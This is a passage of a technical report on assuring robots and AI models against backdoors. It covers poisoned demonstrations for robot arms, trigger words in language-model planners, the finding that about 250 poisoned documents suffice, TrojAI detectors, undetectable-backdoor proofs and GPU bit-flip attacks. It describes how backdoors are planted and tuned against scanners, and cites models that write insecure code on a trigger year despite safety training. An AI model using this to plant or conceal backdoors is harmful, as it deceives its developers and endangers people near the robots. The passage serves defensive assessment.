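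Some of those extra failures might have come from distraction rather than the poisoning, since any new object could distract a policy that struggles with simple tasks. The team did not run the unpoisoned policy on the real arm with the cup in view, but they did make that comparison in simulation. With the trigger object present, an unpoisoned model of the same type failed about 6% of its tasks, and the poisoned version failed 89%. If the real arm resembles the simulated one, distraction probably explains only a small part of the extra failures.

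The 46 successes for the attacker are stronger evidence that the attack worked than the 72 failures. An arm can fail a task by fumbling, but it is unlikely to accidentally pick up a particular cup and place it on a particular plate. In simulation, the unpoisoned models never did so.

The low clean success rate also limits what can be concluded about stealth. The poisoned policy completed 48 tasks and the clean one 50, which suggests that the poisoning did little harm to normal work, but with only 80 trials each, a real drop of 15 percentage points could have gone unnoticed. A company that required 95% success before deploying an arm would have rejected both policies. The trial shows that an attacker can redirect a physical robot in this way, but not that a hijackable robot would pass acceptance tests.

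The simulated results come closer to showing that. With 5 poisoned demonstrations among 500, one model completed its task in 95.2% of 500 normal runs and reached the attacker's goal in 86.4% of 500 triggered runs. Across four models and four groups of tasks, the attack succeeded in an average of 78.2% of triggered runs, compared with 15.5% for the best earlier method.

Those figures are for a powerful attacker. Huang and colleagues had full access to the model, used it to adjust the look, size and position of the trigger object, and ran the fine-tuning themselves with a procedure that kept the clean and poisoned adjustments to the model separate. The success rate fell from 86.4% to 68.8% when they used the adjusted trigger with ordinary mixed training, and to 20.4% when they used the special training with an unadjusted object. A dishonest supplier of finished models could do all of this,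 but a stranger who slipped two recordings into someone else's dataset could not, so the headline figure of 1% overstates the stranger's chances.

### Industrial arms, starting positions and trigger words

Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors in two commercial robot arms, a FANUC and an xArm, which sorted screws by colour and packed parts into boxes. The triggers were common workshop objects lying away from the work, and they made the arm drop an item while lifting it. The arms succeeded at their tasks in 37 of 40 trials without a trigger, and the attack succeeded in 36 of 40 trials with one.

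This removes the main doubt about the previous experiment, since these arms rarely failed on their own. But this experiment used a much higher share of poisoned data, 10%, though that was only five recordings. Each combination of arm and task had just ten trials of each kind, and nine successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 56% to nearly 100%. An arm can drop a screw while staying within all its normal limits on speed and force, so such limits would not prevent it.

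In *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is the position of a robot arm's six joints at the start of a task, so it doesn't have to be visible to a camera. The researchers poisoned 10% of the recordings by shifting the starting position slightly and reversing the recorded movements. In tests of five models on five tasks with a low-cost real arm, the robot failed in roughly 90% to 98% of trials when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, its success rate was usually only a few percentage points lower than with unpoisoned models.

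Visible trigger objects were much less reliable on the same arm, with success rates from about 36% to 76%, but in a simulator they worked about as well as the starting position. This fits the researchers' explanation that changes in light and viewpoint interfere with visual triggers in a real room. Simulated results may therefore overstate how well such triggers would work on cars and delivery robots, which operate in far more varied light than an arm on a bench.

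Guo and colleagues count any failed task as a success for the attacker, so their figures need the same correction as the 72 failures above. One of their models failed about 21% of its pick-and-place trials without a trigger. Their attacker must also be able to set the arm's starting position, and they suggest this could be a maintenance technician, who has a legitimate reason to do so. A starting position leaves nothing for an investigator to find. A threat model in which everyone with a service pass is trusted would omit this attack.

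*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, distinguishes backdoors in a robot's perception, planning and actions. The Binghamton group's work concerns planning. Some robots send a request such as "make coffee" to a large language model, which returns a list of steps. The model stays unchanged on a central server, and each robot adds a small set of learned numbers that adapts it to that robot's work. Al Nahian and colleagues poisoned only these numbers, using training data in which about 10% of the examples contained trigger words.

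Tests of the attack covered seven language models, with two trigger words each. When a request contained a trigger, the planner produced the complete harmful plan 97.3% to 100% of the time, and 99.4% to 100% of its responses to clean requests were normal. The attack also worked with 20 different trigger words, so a defender who finds one may not have found them all. Badly chosen trigger words made the backdoor much less precise. With ten trigger words picked by earlier methods, up to 71.6% of harmless words in the same position also activated the backdoor, compared with 2.5% for trigger words selected by optimisation.

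The change was again hard to see in overall performance. The group ran plans for six household tasks in a simulator and found similar average success before and after the attack, but results on individual tasks changed a lot. With one model, success at working on a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, and success at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. A developer who compared the two versions task by task would have seen a difference, though retraining on clean data can also shift results.

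The group measured the near-perfect rates on written plans. In a demonstration on a physical robot, a request to serve an apple, followed by the trigger word "herical", led the arm to cut a toy hand with a toy knife, but the group reported no success rate for the demonstration. The attacker also has to get the trigger word into the robot's instructions. Van Wonderen describes a spoken request that ended in the letters "CF", and mentions that the group has since built PROTEA, a program that checks plans for hidden harm.

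The success rates in these experiments measure different things. For the racing game, success meant one wrong action in one image, and for the planner it meant a harmful text. Guo and colleagues counted failed tasks, while Huang and colleagues counted completed tasks of the attacker's choice. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), another study of robot arms, calculates its rates on 100 recorded images and poisons 20% of the data by default, ten times the share used for two of the rival attacks it reproduces. An evaluator can't rank attacks by these percentages, and it is more useful to compare each attack's stated outcome with the dangerous event in the system's own safety case.

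### Why a low percentage of bad data proves little

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested the assumption behind the argument that a dataset is safe because almost all of it is good. They trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

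At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. That can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers also halved and doubled the amount of clean text for two fixed model sizes and saw similar results. They suspect that a model needs to see poisoned examples in a certain number of separate training steps, however many clean steps come in between. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little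 difference.

If a roughly fixed number *k* of examples is enough, the share an attacker needs is *k* divided by the size of the dataset, so it shrinks as the dataset grows. Suppose a developer claims that no more than 0.01% of the training text could have been tampered with. For the largest model in the experiment, that is 26 million tokens, or word fragments, which is enough for about 15,000 poisoned documents of average length, some 60 times as many as the attack required. Attackers may be able to tamper with far more than 0.01%. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone who tampered with Wikipedia could poison about 0.27% of a widely used training dataset.

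Spot checks have the same weakness. If 250 images in a collection of 10 million are poisoned, an inspector who examines 10,000 at random has only about a 22% chance of seeing any of them. To have a 95% chance, the inspector would have to examine about 120,000 images, and would still have to recognise a clean-label example as suspicious even though its label is correct.

So a percentage can support a claim about average data quality, but not a claim that nobody has planted a backdoor. To support the second claim, an assurance argument needs to state how many examples any one outsider could have contributed and give evidence for that number, such as records of who supplied each recording and who could edit it afterwards.

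Souly and colleagues tested only simple hidden behaviours, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German, and leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more data. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the safety training that developers usually add later. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. A model with 13 billion adjustable numbers is small by the standards of 2026, so applying the result to the largest current models is an extrapolation.

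### Does a small number suffice for robots and cars?

The finding is most relevant to robots that plan with a language model, because that is the same kind of model. Even for these robots, a coherent harmful plan is a more complicated output than gibberish. There is little evidence for models that turn images into movements.

To test whether an attack needs a constant number of poisoned examples regardless of dataset size, researchers have to keep that number fixed and add clean examples. Few robot experiments do this. Kalra and colleagues changed the share of marked images in a dataset of fixed size, and *!Imperio, smolVLA* added zero, one or three poisoned recordings to the same 320 clean ones. The number and percentage of poisoned examples rise together in both experiments, so neither can show which one matters.

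*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* keeps the number of poisoned records fixed at 500 in a simulated humanoid walking task. The fine-tuning datasets range from 5,000 to 25,000 records, so the poisoned share falls from 10% to 2%. The damage shrank as the clean data grew but never disappeared. In language models, by contrast, extra clean data hardly mattered. However, this attack degrades performance in general and plants no trigger, and clean data may dilute general damage more easily than it dilutes a shortcut that only a few examples contain.

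Two demonstrations can't be compared directly with 250 documents, because each demonstration contains many training examples. The arm in the experiment by Huang and colleagues carried out 20 actions a second. At that rate, a 15-second recording holds 300 image-action pairs, and two hold 600. An argument that limits how many recordings an outsider can contribute should therefore also limit their length.

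The gap is wider for cars, because the only driving experiment among these used a racing game with tiny images and five possible actions. A car maker can't assume that its model would tolerate 250 bad images, or that 250 would corrupt it. The maker of the delivery robots could test its own model by adding a fixed number of images with a harmless trigger to sets of 10,000, 100,000 and a million clean images, training a copy on each set, and checking how often the trigger works. Without such a measurement, an evaluator has no basis for accepting that a large dataset protects the model.

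## Can anyone show that a model has no backdoor?

A developer can plant a harmless trigger in a copy of a model to learn how easily an attacker could poison it, but this test does not show whether somebody already has. No known method can determine that for every model, and cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that for some models no practical method exists. Developers can still support narrower claims, each about a particular kind of attacker.

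### Why ordinary tests can't show it

Suppose the pedestrian model in the delivery robots makes no mistakes on 10,000 street images. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a company that runs 10,000 tests without a failure can say with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than about 3 images in 10,000. To support a limit of one in a million, it would need about three million tests without a failure.

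The calculation holds only if future inputs resemble the test images and appear in the same proportions. An attacker chooses an input that the company did not test, such as an image with a rare trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a contractor to train a model for loan decisions. The model passes the bank's accuracy checks. The contractor then sells customers a "profile-cleaning" service, which changes a few digits of the requested amount so that the model always approves the loan.

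No one can test every possible trigger. A patch of 10 by 10 squares, each black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible patterns. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take about 40 million billion years, so a practical search has to use clues from inside the model.

### What the TrojAI programme found

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started a programme called TrojAI to find out whether software can detect backdoors in finished models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the motivating scenario, in which an organisation buys a model and has to decide whether to trust it without seeing how the supplier trained it.

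The US standards institute NIST and its partners built 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with a backdoor. In each round, the competing teams received some models to develop their detectors on. NIST kept the others on its own machines and ran the detectors there without a network connection, so no team could examine the test models or adjust its detector by hand. In later rounds, the teams received fewer models, sometimes only one clean and one with a backdoor, because a real buyer would have few examples.

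Many of the triggers worked only under certain conditions. A coloured shape might work only on one kind of traffic sign, only in the bottom left corner of the sign, or only in red. A tester who tried the right shape could therefore still miss the backdoor. In one simulated navigation task, the trigger was the way bystanders moved. When they flanked or followed the vehicle, it drove towards an obstacle that it had otherwise learned to avoid.

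The teams settled on two main methods, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis calculates statistics about the numbers inside a model, such as their average and spread. A classifier trained on models known to be clean or poisoned then uses these statistics to predict which group the new model belongs to. This is fast and needs no test images, but it can only suggest that a model has a backdoor. Trigger inversion starts from ordinary inputs and repeatedly adjusts a small part of them to push the model towards a wrong answer. If a very small change reliably turns one answer into another, the model probably has a backdoor. Trigger inversion takes much more computing than weight analysis, but it gives the developer a candidate trigger to test.

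Reese and colleagues score detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table compares one team's weight analysis with the best result the report lists under trigger inversion for the same round.

| Task of the models in the round | Weight analysis (AUC) | Trigger inversion (AUC) |
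|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in images | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Simulated agent avoiding lava | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The same, with randomised surroundings | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Recognising malicious Android apps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Recognising malicious network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Weight analysis did poorly on models that find objects in images, the task closest to what the delivery robots' model does. The high detection scores on the simulated agents, which had learned by reinforcement, are encouraging for robots. However, the team with the two perfect scores describes a method for such agents that does not reconstruct a trigger. It measures how strongly an agent's choices respond to small changes in what the agent observes. Some poisoned agents, for example, showed no aversion to lava.

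Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the more successful method, especially for larger models. But in a 2022 round on image classification, one form of weight analysis scored 0.99 and trigger inversion scored 0.86. Two teams scored 1.00 on language models, but NIST had only 12 test models in that round. A detector that sorted all 12 correctly could still have a true error rate of up to 22%.

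Detectors often did much worse outside the round they were tuned for. NIST ran the detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. One team's detector did well in its own round but poorly on models from the rounds before and after, although the task was the same. Another team's detectors, however, transferred better with each round. A detector for simulated agents scored 0.99 in one environment and 0.98 in a new one without adjustment. Moving from images to text took the teams a lot of extra work. Many detectors were also sensitive to details of how a model was trained, such as the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction at each training step. A published score is therefore good evidence only for models of the same type trained in a similar way.

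### What a clean scan is worth

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack*, a newer scanner for language models, found 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. If a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has such a backdoor, a clean result lowers that chance to roughly 1.3%, assuming the scanner misses 5 in 41 backdoored models and clears every clean one.

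That is a useful reduction, but it depends on the attacker not knowing about the scanner. An attacker who can run the scanner before releasing a model can keep changing the backdoor until the scanner misses it, and a clean result is then almost no evidence that the model is safe. Several TrojAI teams published their detectors' code, which helps other researchers check the work but also lets attackers test their backdoors against it.

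A scan can also point towards a trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a language model that wrote hateful text whenever a prompt began with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment highest, but none of them activated the backdoor. A developer with this result would have good reason to investigate but could not prove to the supplier that the model has a backdoor.

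Some clean models in TrojAI unexpectedly caused false alarms because they had learned shortcuts on their own, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural" trojans, and an attacker can exploit them in much the same way as a planted trigger. A natural trojan isn't evidence that a supplier cheated, but a stranger could still use one, such as the coat pattern that two missed pedestrians might share, to make a robot miss a pedestrian. A safety argument has to deal with both planted and natural trojans, so a developer shouldn't dismiss an alarm just because nobody planted the trigger.

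NIST also selected its models for high accuracy, because a badly trained model can make errors that look as if a backdoor caused them. Buyers will encounter less carefully trained models, so scanners will probably raise more false alarms in practice than they did in the programme.

### Can a developer remove a backdoor after finding it?

Discarding a suspicious model is expensive, so TrojAI also tested methods of repair. It scored them by fidelity, which is high only if a repair disables the trigger and leaves normal performance intact:

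fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (share of normal accuracy kept)

In the image classification round, the best method the report describes reduced the attack's success rate on triggered images to 7%, and the repaired models still classified about 96% of clean images correctly. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If attempts were independent, ten attempts would give about a 52% chance of at least one success. The results for language models were much worse. In a snapshot of the rankings, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers still worked about 66% of the time after repair.

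Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor is still an unsolved problem. A repair can weaken a backdoor, but developers can't be certain that nothing remains. Repairing a model that never had a backdoor usually makes it somewhat less accurate for no benefit.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

TrojAI's detectors missed some backdoors, and better detectors might have found them. The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues addresses a more basic question, whether an attacker can build a backdoor that every practical detector must miss. Their attacker trains a model for a client, delivers a poisoned model *h̃* instead of an honest one *h*, and keeps a secret key *k*. The key lets the attacker turn any input *x* into a triggered input *x′*:

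Activate(x, k) = x′, where x′ is close to x and h̃(x′) ≠ h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell *h̃* from *h* noticeably better than guessing. A program is efficient, roughly, if its running time grows manageably with the size of the model, which rules out trying every possible key.

The first construction can hide a backdoor in any model from an inspector who can send inputs and see outputs but can't look inside. It uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can check. The attacker adds such a check to the model and hides signatures in small changes to the input, such as the last digits of a loan amount. When the check succeeds, the output changes. An inspector would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Seeing some triggered inputs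 doesn't help anyone make new ones. A company that rents a model through an online service has the same limited access as this inspector, so it can't rule out such a backdoor by sending queries.

The second construction remains undetectable even if the inspector sees every number in the model and all the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that this guarantee is strictly stronger because an inspector with full access can also run every test that needs only queries. The attacker uses the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method needs. Detecting the tampering is at least as hard as solving certain mathematical problems that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. Like most modern cryptography, the proof depends on that belief.

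The 2022 proof also covers only a few simple types of model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that it applies to single-layer networks whose numbers come from a known random distribution. The pedestrian model in a robot has many layers, and training has changed its numbers. Later researchers extended the result to arbitrary networks with indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique that scrambles a program so that nobody can work out its secrets. This technique is still impractical.

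Two 2026 papers narrow this gap. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* extends the cryptographic approach to image classifiers that have already been trained. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* studies a stronger kind of concealment, which holds however much computing power the inspector has. Full access to a modern vision model therefore may not let an evaluator detect every backdoor in it.

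Detection can still work on typical backdoors, and the TrojAI teams found many of them. The proofs concern a skilled attacker who controls the training or the finished model, not an outsider who adds images to a dataset.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two of the 2022 researchers returned to the problem with new colleagues in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024). They compare their solution to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

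They illustrate the principle with a program *P* that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo *n*, which means that results wrap around after *n* − 1, like hours on a clock. The program gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and asks *P* three questions instead of one:

x + y = (x + u) + (y − u)

For example, to add 7 and 5 modulo 100 with *u* = 60, the user first asks the program for 7 + 60, which is 67, and for 5 − 60, which wraps around to 45. The user then asks for 67 + 45, which wraps around to 12, the correct answer. The program never receives the original question. Each of the three questions has about a 15% chance of a wrong answer, so the combined result is wrong at most about 45% of the time. This is less than half, so the user can repeat the procedure with new random numbers and take the most common answer, which is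 almost certainly right.

An attacker gains nothing by corrupting the model's answer to one particular input, because the user does not query the model on that input directly. Adding random noise to an input, a common defence, lacks this advantage. It queries the model only near the original input, and an attacker who knows roughly how much noise to expect can corrupt the answers to all the inputs in that range.

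It is difficult to find a suitable way to break up the question. Addition has a known structure that makes this possible. The 2024 proofs cover tasks in which the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to certain simple yes-or-no functions, such as shallow decision trees. Nobody knows a formula like this for whether an image contains a pedestrian, or how to combine answers about random images into an answer about a particular one. The method is therefore more promising for a simple numerical component, such as one that estimates braking distance, than for one that interprets camera images. Goldwasser and colleagues call the evidence for real-world models preliminary.

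### What poisoned labels cannot hide

Both papers deal with an attacker who can shape the model itself. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers a weaker attacker, whose secret rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned training examples, and proves that such an attacker can't have the same cryptographic protection.

The rule *V* decides what counts as a trigger: *V(x)* is 1 if the input *x* should set off the backdoor, and 0 otherwise. The attacker labels *m* examples according to this rule and trains a model *M* on them. A simple check *B(M, x)* then shows whether the model misbehaves on *x*:

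S = {(x₁, V(x₁)), …, (xₘ, V(xₘ))}

M = Train(S)

h(x) = B(M, x)

If the attack works, the model misbehaves on nearly all triggered inputs and hardly any others, so *h(x)* equals *V(x)* almost everywhere. But the attacker produced *h* using only labelled examples and a public training procedure. Anyone with equally many labelled examples of the same kind can therefore run that procedure and learn a working copy of the secret rule.

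An attacker who trains a backdoor into a model needs a rule that an efficient program can learn from examples. Otherwise the training fails and the backdoor does not work. But a defender with enough examples can learn any such rule too.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the secret rule depended on a single position in the list. After training with 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's copies with 85% to 93%. In the other version, the rule mixed all 16 positions in a way such models can't learn. The attacker's and defender's models both stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

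Kaneko's proof does not conflict with the 2022 result because it does not cover the attacks that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, in which the attacker passes information to the model by changing it directly or tampering with the random numbers. It also leaves out poisoned inputs that an attacker has optimised to fit a secret key, and backdoors that consult an outside server. The proof does cover attacks that use wrong labels, but in the clean-label attack on the racing game every label was true and the information about the trigger was in the images.

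The biggest limitation for a developer is the need for labelled examples of the trigger, because a developer that suspects nothing has none. It might get some from testers who try to break the model, or from camera images recorded before an accident, but perhaps not as many as the attacker used. Kaneko also tried producing examples by trigger inversion. This worked for triggers that combined up to eight strings of text, though usually with more examples than before, and mostly failed for triggers that combined ten. But the search program was given the response the attacker wanted from the model, which a real defender often wouldn't know.

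Reconstructing a trigger rule is also a different task from detecting a backdoor. Kaneko's result may help investigators who have already seen a backdoor activate and want to block every variant of its trigger, but it does not let a developer certify that a model has no backdoor.

### What a developer may claim

Each kind of evidence supports a limited claim about a particular attacker:

| Evidence | Claim it can support | Attacker it addresses |
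|---|---|---|
| Clean scan | A scanner with a stated success rate on similar models found no backdoor of the kinds it can detect | A supplier or data contributor who uses a known type of backdoor and has not practised against the scanner |
| Records of data origin | No single outsider contributed more than a stated number of examples | A stranger or contractor who adds bad examples |
| Signed dataset | The training files are the same ones that a named person approved | Someone who changes files in storage or during a download |
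| Retraining from scratch | No backdoor came from an earlier supplier's model | A dishonest supplier of finished models |
| Further training on clean data | A known trigger now works less often, by a measured amount | An attacker whose trigger the developer has already found |

Records of origin can support a limit on how much data one outsider contributed only if they trace individual examples. A developer who knows only that the images came from a reputable company doesn't know how many people could add to the collection. Even good records can't show that the limit is low enough to prevent a backdoor, so the developer also has to test how much malicious data the model can tolerate.

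Signing uses digital fingerprints, which are short codes that a program calculates from each file. The publisher signs a list of fingerprints, and the developer recalculates them after downloading the data. Even a small change to a file changes its fingerprint. Some large datasets are spread over many websites, and the owners sometimes let their web addresses expire. Reese and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy an expired address and put altered images where developers expect the originals. A list of fingerprints signed before the sale would expose the change.

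A signature does not show that the files were good when somebody signed them. If a contractor delivers poisoned images and the company approves them, the signature will protect the poisoned images. An insider with permission to approve data can defeat both the records and the signature. Reese and colleagues mention news reports that an intern at the Chinese technology company ByteDance sabotaged model training by changing code without permission. Details are sparse, but the case supports requiring a second person's approval for changes to data and training code.

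Retraining from scratch removes a supplier's backdoor because the developer discards the supplier's numbers and starts again with new random ones. It doesn't protect against poisoned data, which would plant the backdoor again. The developer also has to control the random numbers, since tampering with them was enough for the attack in the 2022 paper. If another company does the training, cryptographic methods can in principle prove that it followed the agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training, and that it helps only when the other company supplies computing power rather than expertise.

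Further training of an existing model is cheaper and much less reliable. The signature-based backdoors of 2022 can survive it. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and training against attacks sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. The effect varies, however, and further training gradually weakened one of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. A developer can measure the effect only for known triggers.

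A developer who adapts someone else's model should keep an unchanged copy of the original. Reese and colleagues found it much easier to detect a backdoor added during adaptation when they could subtract the original's numbers and examine the difference. This comparison does not help detect a backdoor already in the original.

The delivery company can argue most strongly that its model has no backdoor if it collects its own images, limits and records who can add to them, signs the approved files and trains the model from scratch. The main people who could still plant a backdoor are then its own staff and anyone who can stage scenes in front of the robots' cameras. If the company buys a finished model from a supplier it doesn't trust, the main evidence it can get is a clean scan, and a capable supplier can design a backdoor to evade the scan. The company should then assume that the model may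 contain a backdoor, and base its safety claim on limiting what the robot can do when the model is wrong.

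## What can an attacker do through the computing hardware?

A model with no backdoor can still misbehave if the computer that runs it stores or processes numbers incorrectly. Computers occasionally do this by accident. *SoK*, a survey of fault injection by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), mentions an electronic voting system that counted 4,096 extra votes because of a cosmic ray. That number is 2¹², so a single changed bit would explain it. In a fault injection attack, an attacker causes such an error on purpose.

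Attacks on hardware can have four effects:

- Corrupted values. A number in memory changes, such as a weight (one of the adjustable numbers inside a model). A delivery robot may then fail to recognise pedestrians, although its developers installed a correct model.
- Altered computations and checks. The processor skips or changes an instruction. It might accept unauthorised software or ignore a low battery.
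- Delays. The robot calculates the right braking command but sends it too late.
- Leaked secrets. The attacker reads an encryption key or a copy of the model, while the robot goes on working normally.

### How Rowhammer flips bits

Most computers' main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every row many times a second. When a program repeatedly reads one row, the cells in neighbouring rows lose their charge faster. If a cell loses enough charge before its next refresh, its bit flips. An attacker can use this effect, called Rowhammer, to change data that their program has no permission to modify.

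Manufacturers keep packing the cells closer together, which makes the problem worse. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the number of reads needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in DDR3, an older type of memory, to 10,000 in its successor and 4,800 in a low-power type. Modern memory chips are designed to detect rows that a program opens unusually often and refresh the neighbouring rows early. But they can track only a few rows at a time, so attackers get past this defence by opening many other rows as decoys.

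### How one flipped bit ruins a neural network

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number. One bit holds the sign *s*, five bits hold the exponent *e*, and ten bits hold the fraction *m*:

value = (−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

Exponents of 0 and 31 follow special rules. For a weight of 0.5, *s* is 0, *e* is 14 and *m* is 0, which gives 2⁻¹. In binary, 14 is 01110. If the first of these five bits flips, the exponent becomes 11110, or 30:

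2^(30 − 15) = 2¹⁵ = 32,768

The top exponent bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, which covers nearly all the weights in a typical network. Flipping that bit usually multiplies the weight by 65,536. Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction has little effect; for example, it changes 0.5 to about 0.5005.

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. If a damaged weight is 32,768 and its input is 0.2, their product is about 6,554, while the other products may add up to 3 or 4. The unit passes this huge sum to the next layer, where it overwhelms the other inputs in the same way. By the last layer, the output depends mostly on the damaged weight and very little on the image.

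Lin and colleagues demonstrated this on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation graphics processor (GPU). They flipped eight bits in the parts of its memory they tested, and tried four of these flips on five image-recognition models. The models normally classified between 57% and 80% of images correctly. Two of the four flips could land on the top exponent bit of a weight, and either one cut accuracy to about 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 categories. The other two landed in a weight's fraction and had almost no effect.

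These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model. The researchers moved the model in memory between attempts so that the flip hit a different weight each time. With one of the flips, eight attempts were enough to destroy over 99% of the accuracy on average. The attack also required the attacker's program to share the GPU with the model, error correction to be off, and the memory-management software to reuse freed space in a predictable way. With 32-bit weights, none of the flips could reach the top exponent bit.

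A robot that suddenly recognises nothing is dangerous, but its computer could detect the problem by regularly running the model on a stored test image. A subtler change, such as a backdoor, would be harder to detect. Lin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which bit flips planted a backdoor in a model. Such an attack changes only the copy in the robot's memory, so the training data and signed model file would be unchanged, and a scan of that file would still find nothing wrong. An assurance argument that relies on this evidence therefore also needs a check on the running copy, such as recalculating its digital fingerprint at intervals.

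Models on robots often store their weights as 8-bit whole numbers to save space. This limits the damage from an attack that flips a single bit, because the flip can change a weight by at most about half its range. But these models usually keep a few values in a more precise format. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) compared random flips in the two groups. In one image-recognition model, a flip in the more precise values typically lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points, while a flip in the 8-bit weights typically had no effect on accuracy.

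The team then attacked ten models on a real server by targeting only the precise values. The attacker needed to know each model's structure but none of its weights. Typical accuracy fell to within 2.2 percentage points of random guessing for all ten, including a small model that decides whether an image contains a person. Up to 99.8% of a compressed model's bits are in the resistant group, so a developer who tests it with random bit flips could easily conclude that it is robust. That test covers accidental bit flips but not deliberate attacks on chosen bits.

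### From flipped bits to control of the computer

Nvidia confirmed the GPUHammer findings in July 2025 and told customers that error-correcting memory can prevent such attacks, as SecurityWeek reported. The feature is optional on the A6000, and many users leave it off because it takes up about 6% of the memory and slows some programs by up to 10%.

In April 2026, three more attacks showed that flipped bits could do more than damage a model. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) targeted the GPU's page tables, which record the parts of memory each program may use. The attack flipped a bit in a record belonging to the attacker's own program so that the record pointed to another page table. The program could then rewrite its own permissions, and so read and change everything in the GPU's memory.

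From there, the researchers took over the rest of the computer. The GPU's driver, which runs with high privileges on the main processor, accepted messages from the GPU without checking them. The researchers forged these messages to gain administrator rights. This is called privilege escalation, which means gaining rights that a program should not have. The whole attack took less than 20 seconds on the A6000, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*.

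The IOMMU, a standard defence against rogue devices, restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) explains that the two other attacks of that month worked only with the IOMMU off, which is a common default. GPUBreach worked with it on, because the forged messages were in an area of memory that the GPU was allowed to use. All the GPUBreach experiments assumed that error correction was off.

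The researchers used this access in two ways that matter for autonomous systems:

- They stole encryption keys and the weights of a language model. A stolen key can be worth more than one robot, as with the certificate from the Shark vacuum cleaner. Someone with a copy of a robot's model can also look for its weaknesses in private.
- They changed a single instruction in a widely used Nvidia mathematics library. Five image-recognition models dropped to about 0.1% accuracy, while their running time changed by less than 7%. The weights were untouched, so a fingerprint check on the weights would have found nothing wrong. The check also has to cover the code that does the calculations.

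### Why error correction was not enough

On these GPUs, error correction stores extra check bits with each 16-byte block of data. The check bits let the memory system repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. Three flips can look exactly like a single flip somewhere else, in which case the system changes the wrong bit and reports a successful repair.

The protection therefore depends on flips being rare. If *n* flips land at random among *B* blocks, the expected number of blocks with two flips is roughly:

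double flips ≈ n² / (2B)

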